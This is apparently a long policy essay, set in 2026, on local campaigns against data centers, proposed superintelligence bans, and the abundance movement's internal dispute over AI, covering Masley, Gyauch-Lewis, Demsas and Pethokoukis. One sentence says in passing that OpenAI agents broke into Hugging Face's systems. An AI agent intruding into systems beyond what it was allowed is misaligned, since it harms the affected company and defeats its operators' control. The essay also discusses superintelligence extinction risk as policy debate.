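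If that figure held for the average state and the delays added up, a one-year ban in all 50 states would delay AI by 10 to 21 days, so even a national moratorium would look rather weak. The delays probably wouldn't simply add up, though, because a ban would matter much more in a state with a large training campus, and a ban of several years could cause more delay each year as companies ran out of places to put new chips.

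Masley also distinguishes between training a model and running it for customers. He says frontier training takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. He concludes that new restrictions would mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the models continued to improve. He considers this a bad trade because people who can't try the latest models are less likely to notice how capable AI has become.

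The distinction is real but may be weakening. AI companies now use their own models to help with research, and running thousands of models as researchers takes many computers. A shortage of data centers could slow that work, although a company would probably ration its customers' access before its own.

Masley also worries that voters would see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules on dangerous models, even though a state ban would barely affect frontier training. A politician who had passed a moratorium could claim to have dealt with AI, and a bill on the models themselves might then seem unnecessary.

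Masley insists most on honesty about AI's environmental impact. People often tell him they avoid chatbots because they think each prompt does terrible damage to the environment. He says a prompt uses about as much energy as 10 Google searches, so giving one up for the climate is like stopping the microwave a few seconds early. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he argues more broadly that data centers don't use unusually large amounts of resources.

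AI safety advocates are already asking the public to believe something extraordinary, and Masley thinks they will lose that argument if people catch them using bad statistics about water. Exaggerating the environmental damage can also encourage the belief that AI is a useless waste, which makes it harder to persuade people that it might become dangerously powerful. He adds that nobody senior in AI safety has ever asked him to keep quiet about the statistics.

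Masley is right about the false claims, but the footprint of one prompt is a poor guide to the effect of one building. The Lincoln Institute reports that evaporative cooling at a large site can use five million gallons of water a day, about as much as a small city. Much smaller amounts can cause trouble if nobody has planned for them. Tom's Hardware describes a project that secretly used 29 million gallons in 15 months, or roughly 64,000 gallons a day, before neighbors with low water pressure found out. Masley believes that residents who knew all the drawbacks and benefits would usually choose to allow a data center. That may be true in many towns, though Memphis seems unlikely to be one of them, and the claim needs evidence from the towns themselves.

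### What local opposition might lead to

The best reply to Masley is that local fights may matter mainly for their political effect, while he measures them by how many hours they delay AI. Schneier sees the campaign against data centers as a starting point for wider public control of AI. The campaign has already organized hundreds of groups whose members know how to fill a hearing and win a vote, and AI safety advocates had never built anything comparable.

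A national moratorium could also give AI companies a reason to negotiate a safety law. At present, they can block one and carry on as before. Under the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, they couldn't build large new data centers until a law passed, so delay would cost them money. They might still press for a weak law.

Masley says the main way he could be wrong is if there is a national moratorium with strict export controls, and the November elections made such a moratorium a little more likely. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, found that at least 47 winning congressional candidates supported a federal moratorium. Six candidates for governor who supported moratoriums also won, including Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in Texas and had promised to stop new approvals immediately. Slade and colleagues think these six victories threaten 41 percent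 of the data centers awaiting construction. If the new governors keep their promises, a company that loses one site will have fewer other places to build.

But 47 is less than a tenth of Congress, and President Trump wants the United States to be the world's AI capital. Local victories also don't always spread. Alex Beauchamp, a campaigner at Food and Water Watch, told Teirstein and Yoder that data centers reminded him of the early days of the campaign against fracking. When New York banned fracking in 2014, he had expected other states to follow. Many Republicans had opposed fracking at first, but it became a partisan issue, and only five states have a ban today.

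It is also unclear how many opponents of data centers want limits on AI itself. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the buildings as a proxy for public anxiety about jobs and the power of a few companies. Masley doubts this because very few people mentioned anything resembling AI safety when the climate news site Heatmap asked them to explain their opposition in their own words. These answers are better evidence than a commentator's impression of public opinion, but people who join a campaign over their electricity bills can later change their minds about other issues. Safety advocates could try to persuade them without repeating false claims about water.

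### The dispute of February 2026

Critics on the left think the abundance movement has already sided with AI companies. In early February, Axios reported that Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, would lead Next American Era, a new group supporting the movement. Later that month, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, who writes for the Revolving Door Project, argued in The New Republic that Bustos was typical of a movement with deep ties to the AI industry.

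Bustos had worked as a lobbyist since leaving Congress, and Gyauch-Lewis named OpenAI and the software company Oracle as her two biggest clients. Lobbyists have to disclose their clients, so the names are probably correct, but the ranking seems to rest on the wrong numbers. Gyauch-Lewis cited each company's total lobbying spending for 2025, over $11 million for Oracle and just under $3 million for OpenAI, which doesn't show what either paid Bustos or her firm. The Revolving Door Project also lists both companies as her clients, but this isn't independent confirmation. Her past lobbying work doesn't prove that either company is funding her new group.

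The article is less accurate about funding. It credits Patrick Collison of Stripe with $60 million, half of Coefficient Giving's abundance fund. Coefficient Giving's announcement says several donors, including Collison, gave that half, so his share must have been smaller. Gyauch-Lewis also wrote that "hundreds of millions of dollars" were going to abundance groups. The Breakthrough Journal estimate is tens of millions a year, so the larger figure is plausible only as a total over several years. The article also leaves out that Coefficient Giving has spent many times more on AI safety than on housing reform, which makes it harder to treat money from a Facebook co-founder as proof of support for the AI industry.

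John Arnold is a better example of a possible conflict of interest. He helps fund the movement and recently joined the board of Meta. Mark Zuckerberg said Arnold's energy experience would help the company carry out its long-term plans for AGI. Two trade associations whose members include large AI companies were among the sponsors of the movement's 2025 conference. The speakers included Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, who Gyauch-Lewis says wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, and someone from Nvidia. Inclusive Abundance, a group that helps organize the movement, listed AI as one of its five main policy areas and left out public transit.

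Gyauch-Lewis also thought the data center boom undermined the movement's central idea, that it is hard to build in the United States, because companies are building so many data centers. The residents resisting them rely on public hearings, air quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures that abundance writers blame for the housing shortage. Gyauch-Lewis saw Memphis as an example of what happens without those procedures.

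This argument is weaker than it seems. A company with billions of dollars can survive a delay that would ruin a small developer with an 8 percent loan. Gyauch-Lewis acknowledges that different rules apply to apartments, power lines and data centers. xAI is accused of operating before it had the permits it needed, which is different from receiving them quickly. But the article is right that a law limiting hearings or lawsuits for every kind of project would also help data centers, including badly run ones.

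Jerusalem Demsas replied within days in The Argument's *Stop calling housing regulations “small-bore”*. She noted that critics used to accuse abundance writers of working for property developers and had now switched to data centers. She answered that data center developers were having little trouble and didn't need a movement like the YIMBYs to help them, and that the laws core abundance groups were working on had nothing to do with data centers.

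Most of her article defends housing reform for its own sake. She describes a study by the economists Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber, who compared land prices in Los Angeles County with and without permits already in place. Permits raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent on average, which is the premium developers would pay to avoid the permitting process. They estimate that permitting accounts for a third of the gap between a home's construction cost and its sale price.

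The study puts the cost of permitting at $48 per square foot of land, but Demsas makes the small mistake of multiplying this by the floor area of a 3,000-square-foot house, rather than the area of its plot, to get an extra $144,000. The extra cost would be higher for a house on a larger plot, while apartments on the same land would share it. This doesn't affect her main point, that people can have strong reasons to care about housing rules without any interest in data centers.

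Her claim that data centers were easy to build looked weaker by June, when Data Center Watch reported at least 75 blocked or delayed projects. It still had some basis, since companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure that year. Both writers could find support in these figures, because opponents were stopping some data centers while companies built many others.

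Her claim about the laws depends on what counts as a core group. It may well be true of groups that work only on housing, but three examples compiled by the Revolving Door Project show that prominent abundance groups and writers want easier permits partly for the sake of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's director of energy and infrastructure policy told a House committee that environmental review had held back the power and infrastructure that data centers need. The Institute for Progress published a memo on speeding up permits for gas pipelines and power lines to serve data centers. Derek Thompson has said he hopes that AI's demand for energy will be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform".

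Some of the list's examples are weak. One is a post in which the founder of Inclusive Abundance supports more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology so that the government can better understand and manage AI. The institute develops standards and tests for AI systems, so funding it is closer to what safety advocates want than to what a company seeking less oversight would want.

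On March 11, *An Argument with The Argument* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) answered Demsas on the Revolving Door Project's website and proposed Inclusive Abundance and the Foundation for American Innovation as core groups in the abundance movement. It was friendlier than the original article. Gyauch-Lewis agreed with much of the movement's housing policy and accepted that many YIMBYs were sincere, but thought they were "losing control of the coalition". Gyauch-Lewis wrote that they could prove otherwise by denouncing the AI industry's influence, no longer inviting speakers from Nvidia and the Trump administration, and explaining why blocking a data center is different from blocking homes.

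Nobody in this exchange cited abundance legislators' votes on AI bills, which would be better evidence than the sponsors of a conference. The most obvious example is a 2025 vote in which 215 House Republicans supported a budget bill that would have overridden state and local AI laws for ten years, probably including some limits on data centers, according to the Center for American Progress Action. But the bill was a huge package of taxes and spending, so party loyalty explains the vote better than anyone's view of abundance or AI. Wiener's record contradicts the idea that abundance politicians always side with AI companies, though one senator can't represent the whole movement.

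### AI companies and the demand for energy

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, had made a broader argument soon after Klein and Thompson's book came out. It accepted that abundance writers mainly want housing, healthcare and clean energy. But those writers also blame regulation for scarce energy, and AI companies need a lot of energy quickly. The institute argued that a company can therefore present its need for power as part of a popular plan to build more for everyone, and ask for public subsidies and faster approvals.

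AI Now warns that much of the new energy might not be clean. It points to a House hearing in April 2025 where legislators repeatedly dismissed renewables and noted that China was using coal to power AI. That month, Trump signed an order to expand coal mining, citing demand from data centers. An abundance supporter who wanted solar farms could end up helping to pass a law that leads to new gas plants.

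AI Now says data centers use 4.59 percent of all energy in the United States and that the share has doubled since 2018. AI Now almost certainly means electricity, which is only part of total energy use. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a similar figure for electricity, about 4 percent.

AI Now shows that AI companies want what the abundance movement is asking for, but offers little evidence that they are using the movement to get it. The politicians it describes had their own reasons to support coal, and it doesn't connect them to abundance groups. The Revolving Door Project has since found a better example in the "Abundance & Affordability" agenda published by the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The agenda lists data centers among the reasons to build more clean energy.

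More energy could also help the residents AI Now wants to protect. When supply is fixed, data centers compete with households for power, and prices rise. New power plants and lines would reduce that competition, provided data centers paid their share of the cost. But AI Now wants more than cost sharing. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* recommends local restrictions and statewide or regional moratoriums, and argues that large data centers harm public budgets and natural resources while delivering little of what companies promise.

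### Do these critics address people who want both?

These critics say almost nothing about people who want to deregulate housing and also restrict advanced AI. Gyauch-Lewis praises The Argument for its articles on the "more boondogglish side" of AI, meaning its waste and hype. Kelsey Piper, who writes for the same magazine, thinks nobody should be building superintelligence, but neither she nor Wiener appears in Gyauch-Lewis's article. AI Now wants to restrain the industry because of its market power, pollution and demands on the public, and considers AGI too vague to be a useful idea.

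People who want to deregulate housing, energy and shipping while restricting advanced AI can meet part of Gyauch-Lewis's challenge. Their reasons for restricting superintelligence don't apply to an apartment building, but they also don't apply to a data center that stores hospital records. Their argument justifies limits on training dangerous models, but it is no special reason to let neighbors veto a data center.

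The criticism about timing is harder to answer. Someone who campaigns for both faster permits and a law on frontier models may get only the permits, and will then have helped AI companies expand with no new limits on what they train. A permitting bill could exclude the largest AI data centers, or offer them faster reviews only after limits on training took effect. Apartments and most clean-energy projects could go ahead without waiting for those limits, although a new power line would still help any data center that connected to it. The exclusion would also give AI companies much less reason to lobby for the bill.

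## Pro-growth critics and the abundance movement's own debate over AI

Critics on the left say the abundance movement is too close to AI companies, while James Pethokoukis says it has become too comfortable with people who fear AI. He supports the movement's push for growth and addresses readers of his newsletter, Faster, Please!, as fellow "pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers". He sees the call to ban superintelligence as an expression of a familiar fear of progress.

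### Whose ban was he answering?

In the summary of his September 21 article on AI "techno-panic", Pethokoukis says that some people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of technology-driven capitalism. He calls their demands for a permanent ban on superintelligence "inevitable", but the summary doesn't name anyone. Bernie Sanders is the most likely person he had in mind. Sanders had announced his bill on September 3, though he and Greg Casar didn't unveil it until almost three weeks later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. It also used the words "permanent ban", but the phrase is too common for the match to be strong evidence that Pethokoukis meant Sanders.

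Sanders would be a strange example of panic finding a home in the abundance movement, because he doesn't belong to it. Matthew Yglesias does, and he published an essay on rogue AI a week before Pethokoukis's article, but he didn't ask for a permanent ban. Kelsey Piper came closer to asking for one in 2025, when she said that nobody should be building superintelligence. If Pethokoukis had Yglesias or Piper in mind, he attributed a harsher policy to them than they had proposed.

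"Techno-panic" is also a stronger accusation than "fear". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, an earlier critique of AI alarm, uses the word for a response that uses scare tactics and exaggerated threats to push the public into extreme measures. It accepts that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue about them calmly. By that standard, wanting a ban doesn't by itself make someone a panicker. Piper, for example, disagreed with about half of the best-known argument for human extinction before she reached her conclusion.

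### Up Wing and Down Wing

Pethokoukis divides politics into an Up Wing that welcomes technological progress and a Down Wing that resists it. His newsletter, Faster, Please!, sorts each week's news under the two headings, which *FP! Week In Review #37* explains as "pro-progress and anti-progress". The division cuts across parties, so a socialist who blocks a data center and a conservative who blocks a wind farm would both be acting as Down Wingers.

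Pethokoukis's view of history helps explain why this matters so much to him. According to *Accelerating to Where?* in The New Atlantis, he thinks the postwar age of progress began to end around 1972, the year of the last Apollo moon landing, or 1973, when a long recession started. Productivity growth stalled, good ideas became harder to find and science fiction became gloomier. He accepts that much of this was beyond anyone's control, because inventors had already made the easiest discoveries. But someone who has waited 50 years for progress to speed up again has good reason to be suspicious of attempts to stop the most promising new technology.

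A single scale has no obvious place for Zvi Mowshowitz, who would be an Up Winger on nearly every subject except superintelligence. A defender of the scale could say that superintelligence matters more than all the other subjects combined, so his view on it alone puts him in the other wing. Pethokoukis suggests something similar when he writes that this could be the final fight between the two wings if AI proves as powerful as its most enthusiastic believers expect. But a mistake with a technology that important could also outweigh the gains from all the others.

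Opponents of an AI slowdown don't fit the scale neatly, either. Noahpinion's *Roundup #88*, from September 18, 2026, lists five groups of them:

- the Trump administration, which worries about economic growth
- investors who might lose money
- libertarians and techno-optimists who object to regulating progress on principle
- China hawks
- progressives who have spent years insisting that AI doesn't work

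Only the third group clearly opposes a slowdown for Up Wing reasons. Noah Smith describes a "civil war" among progressives between those who think AI is dangerous, including Sanders, and those who think it is fake, including Sanders's former communications director, David Sirota. A progressive who thinks AI is a bubble can therefore oppose a slowdown alongside Pethokoukis, who thinks superintelligence could arrive soon.

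### Does AI safety repeat climate activism?

In his August 1 piece *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, Pethokoukis (2026) distinguished ordinary opponents of data centers from professional activists. He thinks ordinary residents mostly object to the electricity, land and water a data center uses, and worry less about lost jobs or runaway machines. Activists, in his view, use data centers as a convenient way to attack AI, but really oppose people's freedom to pursue material progress. He says the same interests once called climate change humanity's ultimate challenge and demanded social upheaval to prevent extinction, and have now moved on to AI.

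He is probably right about the residents, since few of Heatmap's respondents mentioned anything like AI safety. He also has a point about some of the activists. The Food and Water Watch campaigner who compared the fight against data centers to the early fight against fracking had worked on both. Sanders has supported both a moratorium on data centers and a ban on superintelligence.

But many of the people most worried about AI have worked in the AI industry. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed the letter about slowing automated AI research. Most of these people build AI for a living, so they are unlikely to oppose material progress.

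Pethokoukis also says that carbon pollution is "a real problem", but he objects to how much climate activists wanted society to change. If AI safety follows the same pattern, the danger may be real and some of the remedies excessive. Caleb Watney, who prefers auditors to a ban, could agree with that.

Abundance supporters could make a better comparison with nuclear power. Environmentalists who fought nuclear plants may have made climate change worse, because nuclear power is one of the largest sources of electricity that produces almost no carbon. Limits on AI could similarly delay research that would make AI safer or help protect people from engineered viruses. The size of the delay would depend on the limits. If governments stopped companies from training more powerful models, researchers could still study the existing ones, but a general shortage of computers would slow researchers as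 well as companies.

### Economic reasons for calm

In July, Pethokoukis wrote in Faster, Please! that people should be "thinking hard right now" about superintelligence's possible effects on society, the economy and national security. In the same article, he compared Plan A to the mood of early 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause.

He stays calm largely because he expects the economy to absorb AI slowly. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* (February 2026) notes that fewer than one in five American businesses had adopted AI, and that factories took decades to reorganize around electricity. People may also choose to work less as they get richer. And when AI makes some services very cheap, people spend more of their money on health care, education and other services that still take a lot of human time. Productivity grows slowly in those services, so average productivity rises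 less than AI's most impressive uses suggest.

His last reason comes from the economist Charles Jones, who compares the economy to a system of pipes in which the narrowest one limits the flow. If a new medicine needed four years of laboratory research and eight years of trials and approval, AI that made the laboratory work ten times faster would reduce the total from 12 years to 8.4. Halving the time for trials and approval would reduce it to eight years without AI. This is a good argument for deregulation, and Watney makes a similar one about housing, energy and permits.

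This argument is weaker against restricting superintelligence, because people who fear extinction aren't mainly worried that the economy will grow too fast. AI can do harm before most American businesses adopt it, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Forecasts of economic growth can at least be checked. According to Noahpinion, several people in the AI industry have publicly bet that growth will reach 15 percent, and most of those betting against them are economists. Since its boom began, China has grown that fast in only one year, when it was still very poor.

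### Alternatives to a ban

Reason has published two other arguments against stopping AI. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) warns that a moratorium would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. It describes a 19th-century cartoon of a telegraph worker who died in a tangle of electric wires, and says we should be glad nobody responded with a moratorium on electricity in 1889. But it also warns that governments could use AI for mass surveillance or to kill innocent people. Anthropic had refused to sign a Pentagon contract without a promise that its AI wouldn't be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The article proposes training AI models to respect people's liberty, arguing that governments can't be trusted to restrain themselves.

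This has more in common with the case for restricting superintelligence than it seems. The article approvingly quotes Edward Snowden's advice to "design against the worst possible case", and Piper wants people to do the same. Training models to behave ethically would be an excellent solution if companies knew how to do it reliably, but Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has admitted that his company has no plan yet.

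Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, also writing in Reason, doubts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, but he finds only a "daisy chain of thought experiments" and a definition of intelligence that assumes their conclusion. It is fair to demand such evidence from people who consider extinction nearly certain, but a much smaller chance of extinction could still justify a delay.

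Other technology optimists think fighting every restriction is bad politics. *Regulate AI now—or else?*, an April 2026 article in James Pethokoukis's newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes the argument of Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht thinks regulation is inevitable and will be worse the longer its opponents delay it. He wants them to support moderate guardrails now, before panicked voters demand a pause. Pethokoukis agrees that the political pressure is real but also sees a case for keeping calm.

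Leicht's warning looks more plausible than it did in April, now that Texas has frozen data center approvals and Congress has a bill to ban superintelligence. But refusing to compromise hasn't yet hurt AI companies much in Washington.

### A narrow exception or a general fear?

People who want to ban superintelligence argue that opposing one technology is different from fearing technology in general. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, made this point in September, though he wasn't answering Pethokoukis and doesn't write as a member of the abundance movement. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy. He would ban only superintelligence, which he describes as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control.

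ControlAI has given congressional offices of both parties a draft bill based on this distinction. On September 8, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, with cross-party support. Miotti contrasts a ban with the "pacing" of AI development that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for. He thinks pacing would slow all AI and still do nothing to prevent extinction.

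The distinction answers the charge of general technophobia but is difficult to put into law. Regulators would have to decide whether a model might become uncontrollable before a company trained it, because it would be too late once they found out, so they would have to inspect some models that turned out to be harmless. In his August article, Pethokoukis accused the "AI safety establishment" of "printing the permission slips", and he is right that even a narrow ban would require some companies to get permission. A computing threshold that only a few companies reach would spare everyone else the paperwork, at least while training such models remains expensive. The Sanders–Casar bill is much broader than such a rule.

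A survey could also test Pethokoukis's theory. If a general fear of disruption explains why people want to ban superintelligence, the same people should tend to oppose new apartments, nuclear plants and self-driving cars. Mowshowitz, Yglesias and Scott Wiener don't fit this pattern, but three well-known people aren't enough to establish how common the pattern is among voters.

### How the conference organizers handle the disagreement

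The Breakthrough Journal essay that the Abundance conference's producer wrote after the midterms describes a public turning against solar farms, housing and aluminum smelters as well as data centers. It presents this hostility as part of a future in which YIMBYs, nuclear supporters and advocates of more effective government fail to work together. The essay gives Pethokoukis's theory some support, though it is an organizer's impression and not a survey.

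The producer says the movement needs the public to change its mind about infrastructure and institutions if it is to solve the housing crisis, quadruple the energy supply, reform civic institutions and build "the Machine God", a joking name for an extremely powerful AI. Mowshowitz or Piper could share the first three goals, but such an AI is the one thing they don't want people to build.

Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that this kind of language leaves people debating whether the god will be good or evil. In its view, people who want to delay such a machine and people who want to build it as soon as possible dominate Washington's debate. It favors treating AI as a social and cultural technology instead. Derek Thompson's question of whether AI is a "normal" technology leaves room for a view like this inside the abundance movement.

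The abundance movement's organizations, including the Abundance Institute and the Institute for Progress, disagree about AI, and one phrase doesn't commit the movement to building superintelligence. They can still campaign together because most of the movement's work doesn't require agreement about AI. The producer points to hundreds of housing and energy permitting bills that state legislatures have passed in two years, and to progress on nuclear regulation. In November, Congress was close to passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the producer describes as the result of years of campaigning for more energy.

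Keeping AI out of these campaigns helps hold the coalition together, but a member who wants both faster permits and limits on frontier models would eventually have to raise the subject, even if it divided the group.

Money may discourage abundance organizers from attacking AI companies. The producer admits that the movement is often aligned with "the interests of capital" and says that AI profits increasingly finance new research institutions. The essay puts philanthropic support for the climate movement at about $9 billion a year, far more than abundance groups receive. Organizers who hope to close some of that gap with AI wealth have a reason to avoid such attacks.

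The 2025 conference had a speaker from Nvidia. Abundance 2026 is due around early December, and its producer expects hundreds of people from dozens of organizations. Inviting someone like Piper to defend an exception for superintelligence there would be a good way to find out how much support the idea has.

### The dispute after the November elections

Organizers may be less willing to risk a split if the movement is weak. Its supporters and observers disagreed about its strength after the Democrats' large victory on November 3. A week later, Christian Britschgi, who writes Reason's housing newsletter, published *Death of the Abundance Agenda?* He likes much of the agenda and thinks looser zoning and fewer environmental reviews would make housing and energy cheaper, but he considers the idea that Democrats need the agenda to win elections finished.

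When Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book came out in March 2025, the Democrats had just lost to Donald Trump, and many voters associated the states and cities they ran with high costs and incompetence. The book seemed to offer the party a way to recover, but Democrats won in 2026 without adopting its agenda. The cost of living was voters' biggest concern after government corruption, yet Britschgi reports that they rejected abundance-style ballot measures that would have cut costs. He thinks few people vote mainly on zoning, and those who do still care about which party wins. Deregulation also takes years to bring prices down, so it does little to help a politician in the next election.

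The Breakthrough Journal essay looks at laws instead of votes and concludes that the abundance movement is doing well. Its author thinks abundance policies are becoming normal practice at every level of government. American voters regularly turn against the party in power, and the author argues that the movement is well placed to survive this because it has allies in both parties.

Britschgi and the producer could both be right, because a law can pass without winning anyone many votes. Politicians may even find it easier to change a permitting rule that most voters have never heard of. Wiener made housing central to his campaign and won, but he was running against another Democrat in San Francisco, so his victory doesn't show that housing reform would help Democrats beat Republicans.

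AI wasn't central to this disagreement. Britschgi's argument is about prices, zoning and party loyalty, and the producer's evidence of success is mostly about housing and energy. Pethokoukis had predicted in the title of a September 11 article that affordability was more likely than AI to be the election's big issue, and it seems he was right.

But voters also approved limits on data centers in nearly every local measure that day. Together with the defeats Britschgi describes, these results suggest that many people wanted less building of several kinds, although the data center measures were voted on in an unusual group of places. Someone campaigning for both apartments and AI limits may have a much harder time persuading voters about the apartments.

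The 2028 presidential primaries will give both causes a larger audience. The producer notes that they will be the first with open races in both parties since the abundance coalition emerged. Barack Obama has already advised Democrats to make AI safety one of their main issues, according to Noahpinion. A Democratic candidate could run on both AI safety and housing, as Wiener did, or promise to restrict AI without making it easier to build homes.
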